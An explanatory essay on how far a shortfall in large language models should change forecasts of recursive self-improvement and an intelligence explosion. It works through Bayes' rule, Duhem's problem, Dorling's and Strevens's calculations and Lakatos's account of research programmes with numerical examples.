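# How much evidence about one AI paradigm should shift beliefs about recursive self-improvement

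## Recursive self-improvement, AI paradigms and the three claims at issue

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Some researchers expect RSI to make AI progress accelerate strongly for a substantial period, which is called an intelligence explosion. The idea of RSI is older than any AI system capable of useful research, and for most of its history nobody could say what sort of machine would carry it out. In 2026 the usual candidate is the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text and then usually trained further by trial and reward.

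If LLMs permanently stopped improving tomorrow, someone who had expected an intelligence explosion by 2030 could stop expecting one, expect it later, or still expect it by 2030 but from another kind of AI. Any of these responses might be right or might be an excuse, depending on exactly what the person believed beforehand and why LLMs stopped improving.

### Good's argument and its vocabulary

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence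 far behind.

Good did not specify a technique in this reasoning, and he thought it conceivable that the builders would use DNA. The philosopher David Chalmers also left the technique open when he set the argument out in premises. In *The Singularity* (his term for Good's intelligence explosion), Chalmers (2010) argued that there will be human-level AI, that AI above human level will follow soon after, and that AI far above human level will follow soon after that. He thought the first human-level system might come from simulating a brain, artificial evolution, machine learning or even direct programming, though he doubted the last.

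This neutrality has limits, however. Chalmers's argument requires the first human-level AI to come from an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain simulation is not obviously extendible either, since beyond some point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers replies that a non-extendible method would still greatly help in finding an extendible one. His argument also requires gains in intelligence to bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he regards this as the most promising assumption to challenge. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines would never become more than about a fifth more intelligent than they were at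 the start.

RSI and the intelligence explosion are therefore different things, and much confusion comes from conflating them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "RSI" whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process of improvement feeds back into itself. By this broad definition, RSI has already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 of a "larval version" of it (quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*).

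An intelligence explosion requires much more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. In their account, better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better AI systems, and the cycle repeats. Existing computers would be enough to start it, because better algorithms, data and training methods can be used in the research immediately, whereas new chips have to be manufactured first. A few successful rounds do not show whether the cycle will speed up or die out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for building reliable RSI, notes that even when systems have become better at improving, the gains may not compound over later generations.

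Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people describe it by its speed and suddenness. An intelligence explosion would produce a fast takeoff, but so could other causes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a future kind of AI modelled on the brain will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years. He expects this even without RSI, which would only shorten the interval.

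### Paradigms inside paradigms

A paradigm is a shared way of building AI. Most of the paradigms that matter in 2026 are nested inside one another, though the word suggests separate rivals.

The widest paradigm is machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that people write. Neural networks, one kind of machine learning, consist of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Transformers are deep networks designed so that each piece of a text can draw on the other pieces. Today's LLMs are mostly transformers that have learned to predict text. The narrowest paradigm consists of LLMs that also learn by reinforcement, attempting problems in mathematics or programming and learning from which attempts succeed.

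Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog essay, draws this as an evolutionary tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, transformers from 2017 and models that reason at length before answering from 2024. The essay asks how recent an ancestor AI as general as a human will share with LLMs if it needs a new paradigm.

How much a paradigm's failure would mean depends on how broadly the paradigm is defined. If reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, developers would lose a recent addition to their methods but keep the methods it builds on. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks LLMs themselves are the mistake, but that the first AI as general as a human may still come from deep learning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, expects that AI to combine deep learning with something else. A stall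 in LLMs would fit both men's views, but LeCun could still build on most of the existing tools, while Marcus's approach would need something from outside deep learning. Hardly anyone expects neural networks as a whole to be a dead end. Astral Codex Ten argues that they aren't because the human brain is a neural network, which is suggestive, though artificial networks resemble brains only loosely.

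When an LLM fails at a task, the cause may be a limit of LLMs, of transformers or of neural networks in general. Telling these apart requires a further experiment with a transformer that is not an LLM or a neural network that is not a transformer.

Successful predictions have the same ambiguity. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a very large artificial neural net, learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and have high linguistic ability. For 1965, this is a remarkable description of today's frontier systems. He also suggested that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. He certainly seems to have been right about the paradigm if it is defined broadly as neural networks. If the definition includes the radio links, he was wrong, but that error seems unimportant.

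### Ways of falling short

A paradigm falls short when it delivers less than its proponents publicly predicted. Its progress may plateau in general, it may have a lasting gap in some ability, or it may only be delayed. What one should conclude depends heavily on which of these happens.

Byrnes used to say that LLMs would plateau. He withdrew the word in an early 2026 interview with Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, because it implies that improvement stops along every axis. He pointed out that chess engines have not plateaued, since they keep getting better at chess. He expects LLMs to keep improving but never to match the human brain along some axes, especially in areas far from anything in their training data. For example, he thinks LLMs will never write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help.

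A gap of this kind is evidence against RSI only if AI research needs the missing ability. An LLM that could not run a company might still do good machine learning. An inability to have original research ideas would be more serious, and many researchers suspect that LLMs struggle with this. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already generate many ideas.

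The level at which LLMs plateau matters in the same way. If they plateau before they can do AI research, they will not automate it, but if they plateau later, they may still find something better than LLMs.

Delay is logically the mildest case, because the ability still arrives, even if it is five years late. It is also the hardest to recognise, because a year of flat results fits a permanent plateau and a temporary one equally well. The people with the most at stake will naturally prefer to believe the plateau is temporary.

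### The route, timing and loop claims

"I expect an intelligence explosion" usually combines three claims, some of which can be true while others are false. The route claim is that a named paradigm, such as LLMs, will produce AI able to automate AI research. The timing claim is that an intelligence explosion will begin by a stated date, by whatever route. The loop claim is that if AI comes to do most AI research, progress will then accelerate.

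Good made all three claims within a few lines. He thought it likely that an ultraintelligent machine would involve a neural net, more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century, and beyond question that an intelligence explosion would follow. He was wrong about the date, his bet on neural networks has held up very well, and the explosion remains untested. He did not treat the claims as dependent on one another, since he allowed that the first ultraintelligent machine might not contain a vast neural network.

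Plenty of people hold one claim and deny another:

- Chalmers defended the loop claim in 2010 and rejected early dates. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, while giving it a better than even chance before 2100.
- Byrnes denies the route claim for LLMs and still expects superintelligence in "probably 5–25 years", counting from 2025. He is a slightly awkward example, because RSI is optional in his story, but he does expect AI to become excellent at AI research along the way.
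- Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, leans towards the route claim and denies the loop claim. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) he accepts that LLMs are transforming research work and that self-improvement is real, and argues that it does not lead to a fast takeoff.

There is no entry for someone who holds the timing claim and denies the loop claim, because an explosion that begins by 2030 is, near enough, a case of the loop working. Anyone who doubts the loop must therefore doubt every date. Doubts about LLMs count against a date only to the extent that the date depended on LLMs. Astral Codex Ten argues that a common objection to worrying about AI overlooks this. The objection goes from "LLMs can never get there" to "so it is far off", which follows only if the missing paradigm is itself far off.

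The route claim also doesn't require LLMs to become superintelligent. Chan and colleagues include new paradigms among the advances that an automated research workforce might make, so LLMs could make the route claim true by inventing the paradigm that replaces them. Byrnes considers this possibility and disagrees. He expects humans to make the discovery, using LLMs as helpful tools much as they use search engines and programming libraries. So he and LLM enthusiasts disagree partly about how capable LLMs can become, and partly about whether LLMs can find a new paradigm along the way.

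Only two of the 25 participants interviewed by Field and colleagues clearly dismissed the premise that AI could achieve RSI. The participants disagreed about the timing and the route. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The loop claim also divided them, and technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. The participants were not a random sample of the field. The interviewers invited 182 people and deliberately sought out some who had published on the subject, and those who agreed to talk may well take RSI more seriously than those who did not.

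### Evidence about LLMs and evidence about AI

The three claims help distinguish two kinds of evidence. Paradigm-specific evidence changes the probability of a route claim, and affects the timing and loop claims only through that change. Paradigm-general evidence would affect the timing or loop claim no matter which paradigm was in use.

In the earlier example, LLMs could have stopped improving because text ran short or because good ideas in AI were running out, and a graph of their performance could look the same in both cases. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. A stall caused by a shortage of text would be largely specific to systems that learn from large amounts of human writing. It would greatly weaken the route claim, weaken the timing claim to the extent that claim relied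 on LLMs, and leave the loop claim about as strong as before. If good ideas were running out, each advance would take more research than the last, as has happened in hardware, agriculture and drug development. A new paradigm might soon face the same problem, so a stall for this reason would directly weaken the loop claim.

Some evidence is partly specific to the present paradigm and partly general. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which might slow any loop that depends on repeated training. The three-month figure is specific to the present paradigm (Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system would need a couple of weeks), but training and experiments take some time in any paradigm. Estimates of how quickly AI research runs into diminishing returns are also only partly general, because they come from the history of particular methods.

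As of December 2026, a stall in LLM progress is hypothetical. LLMs have exceeded most expectations, including those of some of their critics. Byrnes conceded to Liron that they can now do more than he would have guessed if forced to. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the AI share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The same standard should apply to this success as to a failure. Someone who would treat the failure of LLMs as evidence only about LLMs cannot then count their success as strong support for the loop claim. The code figures make the route claim more probable, and therefore early dates too, but they do not show that progress accelerates once AI does most of the research. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from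 automation had not yet reached the level needed to start one.

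## How probability theory divides the blame for a failed prediction

Suppose someone gave even odds to an intelligence explosion by 2040, and LLMs then fall short. Probability theory determines exactly how far they should lower that estimate, once they have put numbers on a few earlier beliefs. The number that matters much more than the rest, and that people rarely state, is how likely they thought LLMs were to be the route to an explosion if one was coming.

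### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 0.9 to odds of 9. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

where the Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Say that a flat year for LLMs is half as probable in a world heading for an explosion by 2040 as in a world that is not. The Bayes factor is 0.5. Someone who started at 0.5 moves to odds of 0.5, which is a probability of one third. Someone who started at 0.9 moves from odds of 9 to odds of 4.5, a probability of 0.82.

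How much a flat year should shift the odds between two hypotheses depends only on the Bayes factor, the ratio of the year's probability under one to its probability under the other. If a flat year is equally probable under both, the Bayes factor is 1 and nobody should change their mind, however disappointing the year was.

### Duhem's problem and the motion of the moon

Scientists seldom derive a prediction from a single hypothesis. They also rely on others, called auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the instruments work and that certain small effects can be ignored. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction therefore shows only that at least one of these hypotheses is false, and "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in Deborah Mayo, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, 1996).

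"LLMs will bring about an intelligence explosion by 2040" is a conjunction of this kind. If it proves false, perhaps no explosion is coming by 2040, or perhaps one is coming by another route. The second explanation can look evasive, and Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists commonly regard such resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in human reasoning. He adds that auxiliary hypotheses that rescue a theory can also lead to discoveries. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, dropped the assumption that they knew of every planet, and found Neptune.

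It is sometimes reasonable to rescue a theory after a failed prediction. In 1979, the philosopher Jon Dorling published a calculation on when this is reasonable, which he restated in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). His example has the unusual advantage that astronomers counted the same observations first as a success for a theory and later as a failure.

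The moon appeared to be speeding up very slowly. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the effect from Newtonian theory, which astronomers regarded as a triumph. In 1853 John Couch Adams found that Laplace had left out some terms, and that with them the theory accounted for only about six tenths of the effect. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept trusting Newtonian theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction, or some similar influence on the earth's rotation, was too weak to matter.

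Call Newton's theory T and the assumption about friction A. Dorling guessed that a typical astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, independently of each other. He needed three further judgements:

- If T and A are both true, the observed motion cannot occur.
- If A is false, some disturbance of unknown size is at work, and the observed motion is equally probable whether or not Newton was right.
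- If A is true and Newton was wrong, a rival theory has to explain the motion. Dorling thought that rivals able to do so deserved only about 2% of the probability that astronomers gave to all the rivals together.

Only ratios matter, so we can set the probability of the observation to 1 when A is false. If T, Newton's theory, is true, the observation has a probability of 0.4, the chance that A is false. If T is false, the probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.412. The Bayes factor for T is 0.4/0.412, or about 0.97, which lowers the probability of T from 0.9 to 0.897. The observation counts much more heavily against A. If A is true, the observation requires Newton to be wrong and one of the few suitable rivals to be right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The Bayes factor for A is 1/500, which lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.003.

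If Laplace's calculation had been correct, the same observation would have raised the probability of Newton's theory to 0.996 and that of A to 0.964, according to the 1979 figures reported in a thesis chapter, *The Duhem Problem*. This explains how a success could strongly support a theory even though the corresponding failure would barely count against it.

Newton's theory survived because hardly any rival could explain the moon's motion either, as the 2% reflects. Its starting probability of 0.9 was not the reason, although Dorling had thought something like that before changing his mind by 1982. If T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T ends at 0.56 and A at 0.067, so A still takes nearly all the loss despite starting as the more probable hypothesis.

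When a plausible rival explains the result that contradicted a theory, the theory's probability falls sharply. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose instead, as most rival theories had implied.

The timing claim is in the same position as Marx's theory, not Newton's. Its rival is the view that no explosion will come by the stated date, and anyone who holds that view can easily explain a shortfall in LLMs. Dorling thought it reasonable to dismiss a refutation only if the theory was already much more probable than not and no plausible rival could readily explain the anomaly. A timing claim with a prior probability of 0.5 meets neither condition.

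### Where the numbers come from

Mayo objects that none of this solves Duhem's problem. She calls it a homework assignment in which one takes any verdict that scientists reached and finds the prior beliefs from which Bayes' rule would have produced it. An astronomer who held all of Dorling's degrees of belief with T and A exchanged, including the judgements about what explains the observation, would use the same arithmetic to reject Newton's theory and keep the assumption about friction, and the theorem cannot settle whether this astronomer or Dorling's is right. Exchanging only the starting probabilities is not enough to reverse the verdict, as the figures of 0.56 and 0.067 show.

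Another case from the same literature makes her objection more worrying. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine was measured at 35.83, but the hypothesis predicted 36. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, two Bayesian philosophers, gave Prout's hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements 0.6, the same values Dorling had used for Newton and the tides. The chlorine result lowered these to 0.878 and 0.073, and they concluded that chemists had been reasonable to blame the measurements. But Prout's hypothesis was false, and *The Duhem Problem* adds that chemists on the Continent had doubted it all along. Much the same numbers had protected Newton's theory, in that case rightly. George Darwin wrote in *On the secular effects of tidal friction* in 1879 that astronomers now generally recognised friction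 as a cause of changes in the earth's rotation and the moon's orbit.

The chemists may still have been rational, since a reasonable bet can lose, but their case shows that the output is only as reliable as the 0.9 used as input.

Mayo would rather scientists test the auxiliary hypothesis separately, regardless of anyone's opinion of the main theory. One set of results from the 1919 eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. Arthur Eddington used a detailed analysis of the data to argue that a distorted mirror was responsible. His enthusiasm for Einstein did nothing to support the argument and made his opponents more suspicious.

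This is good advice for LLMs. Researchers can investigate why a model has stalled, and the answer need not depend on what they think about intelligence explosions. But they cannot test whether some other method will lead to one by 2040, because much of that probability belongs to methods that nobody has invented. Mayo quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon on a similar difficulty. To judge how well all the unknown alternatives to a theory would fit the evidence, he wrote, "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science". AI forecasters are trying to do roughly that. Mayo might reply that they should then decline to give a probability, which is a respectable position for a scientist but not much use to anyone who has to plan for 2040. If opinion is unavoidable, it is better to state it as a number that other people can challenge.

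### Strevens's formula

In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), the philosopher Michael Strevens isolated a part of the calculation that needs fewer such numbers. Let H be the timing claim, that an intelligence explosion will begin by 2040, and let L be the claim that LLMs are the route. L counts as true even if LLMs automate AI research and then invent whatever replaces them. P(L given H) is the probability that LLMs are the route if an explosion begins by 2040.

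Now suppose we learn that H-and-L is false, and learn nothing else. Beforehand, H could be true in two ways. The explosion could come through LLMs, with probability P(H)P(L given H), or by some other route, with probability P(H)(1 − P(L given H)). The refutation eliminates the LLM case, so the other route is all that remains of H. The total probability of everything still possible is 1 − P(L given H)P(H). Dividing one by the other gives Strevens's formula:

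new P(H) = P(H)(1 − P(L given H)) / (1 − P(L given H)P(H))

The update is much simpler in odds form. H-and-L is false with probability 1 − P(L given H) if H is true, and with probability 1 if H is false. The Bayes factor is the first probability divided by the second, which is 1 − P(L given H).

Take three forecasters who all give an explosion by 2040 a probability of 0.5 and who disagree only about LLMs.

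| P(L given H) | Bayes factor | P(H) before | P(H) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The same news barely changes one forecaster's belief and nearly eliminates another's, and neither forecaster has made a mistake. Someone with Byrnes's low opinion of LLMs would be in the top row or above it. Accusing them of ignoring the evidence would be unfair, provided they held that opinion before the prediction failed.

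The Bayes factor does not depend on P(H), so two people who disagree sharply about whether an intelligence explosion is coming can still agree on how strongly the closing of the LLM route counts against it. This partly answers the complaint that prior probabilities are subjective. However, P(L given H) is subjective too, and when it is high, the Bayes factor is extremely sensitive to it.

Deep learning, a broad paradigm, illustrates this. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Matthew Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* at one point had 267 forecasters, with a median answer of 95% and a mean of about 85%. ("AGI" is AI as general as a human.) Suppose we use those figures for P(L given H), with L now standing for deep learning as a whole. If the deep learning route closed, P(H) would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 using the median, or to 0.13 using the mean. A difference of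 ten percentage points, which most people would hardly notice when judging something very likely, changes the answer by a factor of more than two. Mayo mentions the philosopher Abner Shimony's advice to leave a fairly high probability for hypotheses that nobody has yet considered, which seems especially good advice here.

Dorling assumed that his two hypotheses were independent, which is sensible for Newton's theory and the tides. H and L are not independent, because an earlier date leaves less time for anything except LLMs to achieve recursive self-improvement. Strevens's formula still works, because it uses P(L given H) rather than P(L), but P(L given H) has to be set separately for each date.

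A forecaster might give an intelligence explosion a 30% probability by 2030 and a 70% probability by 2050. The forecaster thinks LLMs are 95% likely to be the route if it happens by 2030, and 60% likely if it happens by 2050. Evidence that rules out LLMs as a route at any time up to 2050 eliminates scenarios with a total probability of 0.42, leaving 0.58. Explosions by 2030 make up 0.015 of that remainder, and explosions by 2050 make up 0.28. Dividing each by 0.58 lowers the forecast for 2030 from 30% to about 3%, and the forecast for 2050 from 70% to about 48%. The forecaster can therefore consistently abandon an early date almost entirely and still think a later one is about as likely as not.

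### What a shortfall reveals besides the closing of a route

Nobody ever learns just that H-and-L is false. They learn that models stopped improving in a certain year, after a certain amount of spending, with certain kinds of failure. Strevens distinguishes the effect of the refutation alone from the effect of whatever other information the evidence contains. If the evidence E rules out H-and-L, the two effects multiply:

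Bayes factor = (1 − P(L given H)) × P(E given H without L) / P(E given not-H)

The first factor, derived above, represents the closing of one route. The remaining ratio compares the probability of the evidence if an explosion is coming by another route with its probability if no explosion is coming by the date. Evidence purely about LLMs should be about equally probable either way, so the ratio is about 1. Paradigm-general evidence makes the ratio differ from 1.

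In the case of the moon's motion, the refutation alone contributes a factor of 0.4, which would have lowered the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78. The other factor is 1/0.412, or about 2.4, because the observation was much easier to explain with Newton's theory and friction than with the theory's rivals. Multiplying the two gives the factor of 0.97 found earlier. The probability of Newton's theory therefore barely fell because of the additional information, and a defender of the timing claim who wants the same result has to find additional information that is equally favourable.

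That will usually be hard. For the forecaster with P(L given H) = 0.6, if LLMs stall because text has run short, the ratio is near 1 and P(H) falls from 0.5 to 0.29. If they stall because good ideas in AI are becoming scarce, the stall might be half as probable in a world where another route succeeds by 2040 as in a world where none does. The Bayes factor is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and P(H) falls to 0.17. The ratio could exceed 1 if LLMs stalled because companies had moved their money and best researchers to something that worked better, which would be more probable if another route were about to succeed. The ratio would have to reach 2.5 to offset the closing of the LLM route completely and leave P(H) at 0.5.

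A failed prediction can leave a theory more probable than before. In the Einstein–de Haas experiment, physicists tested the idea that tiny circulating currents cause magnetism, and the result differed from the prediction by a factor of two. They took this as strong confirmation, and Dorling thought they were right, because without such currents there was no reason to expect a result anywhere near the prediction. His historical example is someone who predicts an unlikely revolution and gets only the date wrong. Similarly, if a forecaster predicts that LLMs will do all AI research by the end of 2028, and by then they do nine tenths of it, the prediction is false, but most people should become more confident of an intelligence explosion by 2040.

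### An uncertain shortfall, and what follows from success

So far the LLM route has closed for certain. A real shortfall would usually leave it open a little, since LLMs might only be late. Let S be a shortfall that the forecaster defines in advance, for instance that by the end of 2029 LLMs have dropped well below their present trend on a named set of research tasks. Keep P(H) = 0.5 and P(L given H) = 0.6, and suppose that S has these probabilities:

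- 0.1 if an explosion is coming by 2040 through LLMs
- 0.6 if one is coming by another route
- 0.8 if none is coming by 2040

If H is true, the probability of S is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30. If H is false, it is 0.8. The Bayes factor is 0.30/0.8 = 0.375, and P(H) falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

This happens to be close to the 0.29 that the bare refutation produced, because two corrections nearly cancel. The shortfall is somewhat more probable if no explosion is coming (0.8) than if one is coming by another route (0.6), which by itself would lower the figure to 0.23. The remaining chance that LLMs are merely late raises it back to 0.27.

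Now suppose that 2029 ends and the shortfall has not happened. The absence of S has a probability of 0.7 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, so the Bayes factor is 3.5 and P(H) rises to 0.78. Before 2029 the forecaster should have given S a probability of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is

0.55 × 0.273 + 0.45 × 0.778 = 0.5

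which is exactly where the forecaster started. This holds for any choice of numbers. P(H) is always the weighted average of what it would become if S happened and what it would become if S did not, so the expected change is zero. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* stresses that the rule covers the size of the changes as well as their direction.

Anyone who would lower P(H) on a failure must therefore raise it on a success. Suppose someone would drop to 0.27 if LLMs fell short but stay at 0.5 if they succeeded, because they think success would prove nothing. Their expected future probability is 0.375, so 0.5 is already too high. The opposite error is at least as common. Someone who would rise to 0.78 on a success but stay at 0.5 on a failure, because they expect some other kind of AI to come along, has an expected future probability of 0.625 and should already be at 0.625.

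The two movements need not be equally large. If the forecaster had been 90% sure that LLMs would stay on trend, and would still have dropped to 0.27 after a shortfall, then success could raise P(H) only to 0.53. The small rise balances the large fall because it is much more likely. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) uses the same rule to show that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that one of their probabilities will later double. He worries that people who become more alarmed with each new model could have foreseen the improvement and should have been more alarmed from the start.

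By the same rule, anyone surprised by the success of LLMs up to December 2026 should now assign a higher probability to early dates for an intelligence explosion. Those who confidently predicted that success have less reason to change their estimates, because their forecasts already accounted for most of it.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst has argued that some predictable changes of belief are rational when the evidence is ambiguous, so that a reasonable person is unsure what to make of it. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* argues against him. Much of the evidence about LLMs is ambiguous, which is a good reason to define the shortfall before anyone knows whom the definition will favour.

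A subtler error is to judge the shortfall using a value of P(L given H) that the shortfall has already changed. In the example, among the worlds where an explosion is still coming, the share where LLMs are the route falls from 0.6 to 0.06/0.30, or 0.2. The forecaster should use this new figure for later evidence, but not for the shortfall that produced it. Someone who had put the figure at 0.6 might say afterwards, "I never thought LLMs were more than a one-in-five bet", apply Strevens's formula with 0.2, and get 0.44. They may well be sincere, but people's memories of their own probabilities are unreliable, so only a record from before the failure can show which figure they held.

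A wholly new kind of AI is a different case. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, admits that standard Bayesian theory handles such surprises poorly, because it assumes that people have already assigned a probability to everything they might learn. Counting the new idea among "all other routes" doesn't give it a probability of its own. A promising new method might well justify raising P(H) again, but only on the basis of its own results and only once they appear.

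People will often be unsure whether S has happened, since the tests may be disputable or the trend noisy. Hartmann gives the standard rule for such cases, Jeffrey conditionalisation, which averages the probability of H if S is true and the probability of H if S is false, weighted by one's confidence in each case. Someone who is 70% confident that LLMs have fallen short should give H a probability of 0.7 × 0.273 + 0.3 × 0.778, or about 0.42. The rule applies only if the new observations change the probability of S without changing those two conditional probabilities, a condition called rigidity.

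### Why the loop claim hardly moves

The loop claim is conditional, so it needs a separate calculation from the timing claim discussed so far. Let R be the event that AI does most AI research by 2040, and X the event that progress then accelerates strongly. The timing claim is roughly that R and X both happen. Confidence in the loop claim is P(X given R).

Bayes' rule can be applied inside the worlds where R happens:

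new P(X given R) = old P(X given R) × P(S given R and X) / P(S given R)

If LLMs merely fail to reach the point of automating research, the self-improvement loop has never run. Whether they get that far depends on things like the supply of text and the ability to have original ideas, and not obviously on how progress would go afterwards. The shortfall is then about equally probable whether or not the loop would work, so the ratio of those two probabilities is about 1 and P(X given R) does not change. Suppose someone gives R a probability of 0.8 and X given R a probability of 0.5, so that an explosion by 2040 has a probability of 0.4. If a shortfall halves the probability of R, the probability of an explosion drops to 0.2, while P(X given R) remains 0.5.

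A shortfall can still shift the probability of the loop claim slightly, because it changes which kind of AI would run the loop if one ever ran. For example, the loop might work with probability 0.5 for LLMs and 0.6 for other kinds of AI, which might need less training time. If a shortfall cuts the share of LLMs among the remaining routes from 0.6 to 0.2, the overall probability of the loop working rises from 0.54 to 0.58. Other numbers would lower it slightly, and there is little evidence to decide between them.

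The exception is a stall whose cause would also slow an automated researcher, such as good ideas becoming scarcer. Such a stall is more probable if the loop would not work, so the fraction is below 1 and P(X given R) falls.

The loop claim would become much less probable if AI did most of the research for several years and progress kept to its old pace. That outcome might have a probability of 0.1 if the loop works and 0.9 if it does not. The Bayes factor would then be one ninth, and a loop claim that started at 0.5 would fall to 0.1, even though LLMs had completely fulfilled the route claim.

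## When moving to another paradigm is a fair revision and when it is an excuse

If LLMs fall short, many people who expect an intelligence explosion will say it will come from another paradigm instead. Bayes' rule determines how much confidence they should lose, but applying it requires the probabilities they held beforehand, which are easy to misremember. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way of judging such revisions from the public record.

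### Lakatos's account of research programmes

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Lakatos objected that good scientists often keep theories that observation seems to have refuted. For example, if the earth goes round the sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones during the year. Nobody detected that shift until 1838. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos wanted a method that would count such persistence as rational.

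Lakatos therefore judged research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, a few central claims that its supporters agree not to give up. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt consists of the auxiliary hypotheses that turn the core into predictions, such as the masses and positions of the planets. The negative heuristic is the rule that scientists should blame the belt, not the core, when a prediction fails. The positive heuristic is a set of hints about how to change the belt. For example, Newtonians who found a planet off course knew to look for another body pulling on it.

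Astronomers found Neptune by assuming there was an unseen planet, but the same kind of revision failed with Mercury. Newton's theory can explain the shift in Mercury's orbit only if another large body is nearby, and there seems to be none. Astronomers lived with the anomaly for decades, until Einstein's theory explained it.

Lakatos's solution was to judge the whole series of revisions. A programme is progressive if each new theory predicts novel facts and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. A fact is novel if nobody would expect it from rival programmes or common knowledge. Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact also counts as novel if nobody designed the programme to explain it. Mercury's orbit therefore counts in favour of Einstein's theory, because he had been working on other problems.

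Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, used Halley's comet as an example of a successful prediction. In 1686 most people thought comets were warnings from God, and according to a little-known theory of Kepler's, they travelled in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets move in ellipses and come back. Edmond Halley calculated from a short stretch of one comet's path that it would return in seventy-two years, and it did. Lakatos exaggerated when he said that Halley had predicted this "to the minute", but the rival theories gave no reason to expect the comet to return.

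Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists predicted that workers would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no revolutions or conflicts of interest with one another. All these predictions failed. Marxists explained rising living standards with a theory of imperialism, and they later explained the revolution in industrially backward Russia, the Hungarian uprising and the Russian-Chinese conflict. Dorling's example was a single failed prediction, whereas Lakatos objected to a pattern in which Marxists invented every explanation after the event and none led to a successful new prediction.

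### LLMs and the loop claim as separate programmes

LLM development is an engineering programme. Its hard core is roughly the claim that a large enough network trained to predict text, with suitable further training, will acquire general abilities. Its belt is everything developers freely change, such as the data, the network's design and the amount of reinforcement learning. Its novel facts are abilities that critics of the approach did not expect.

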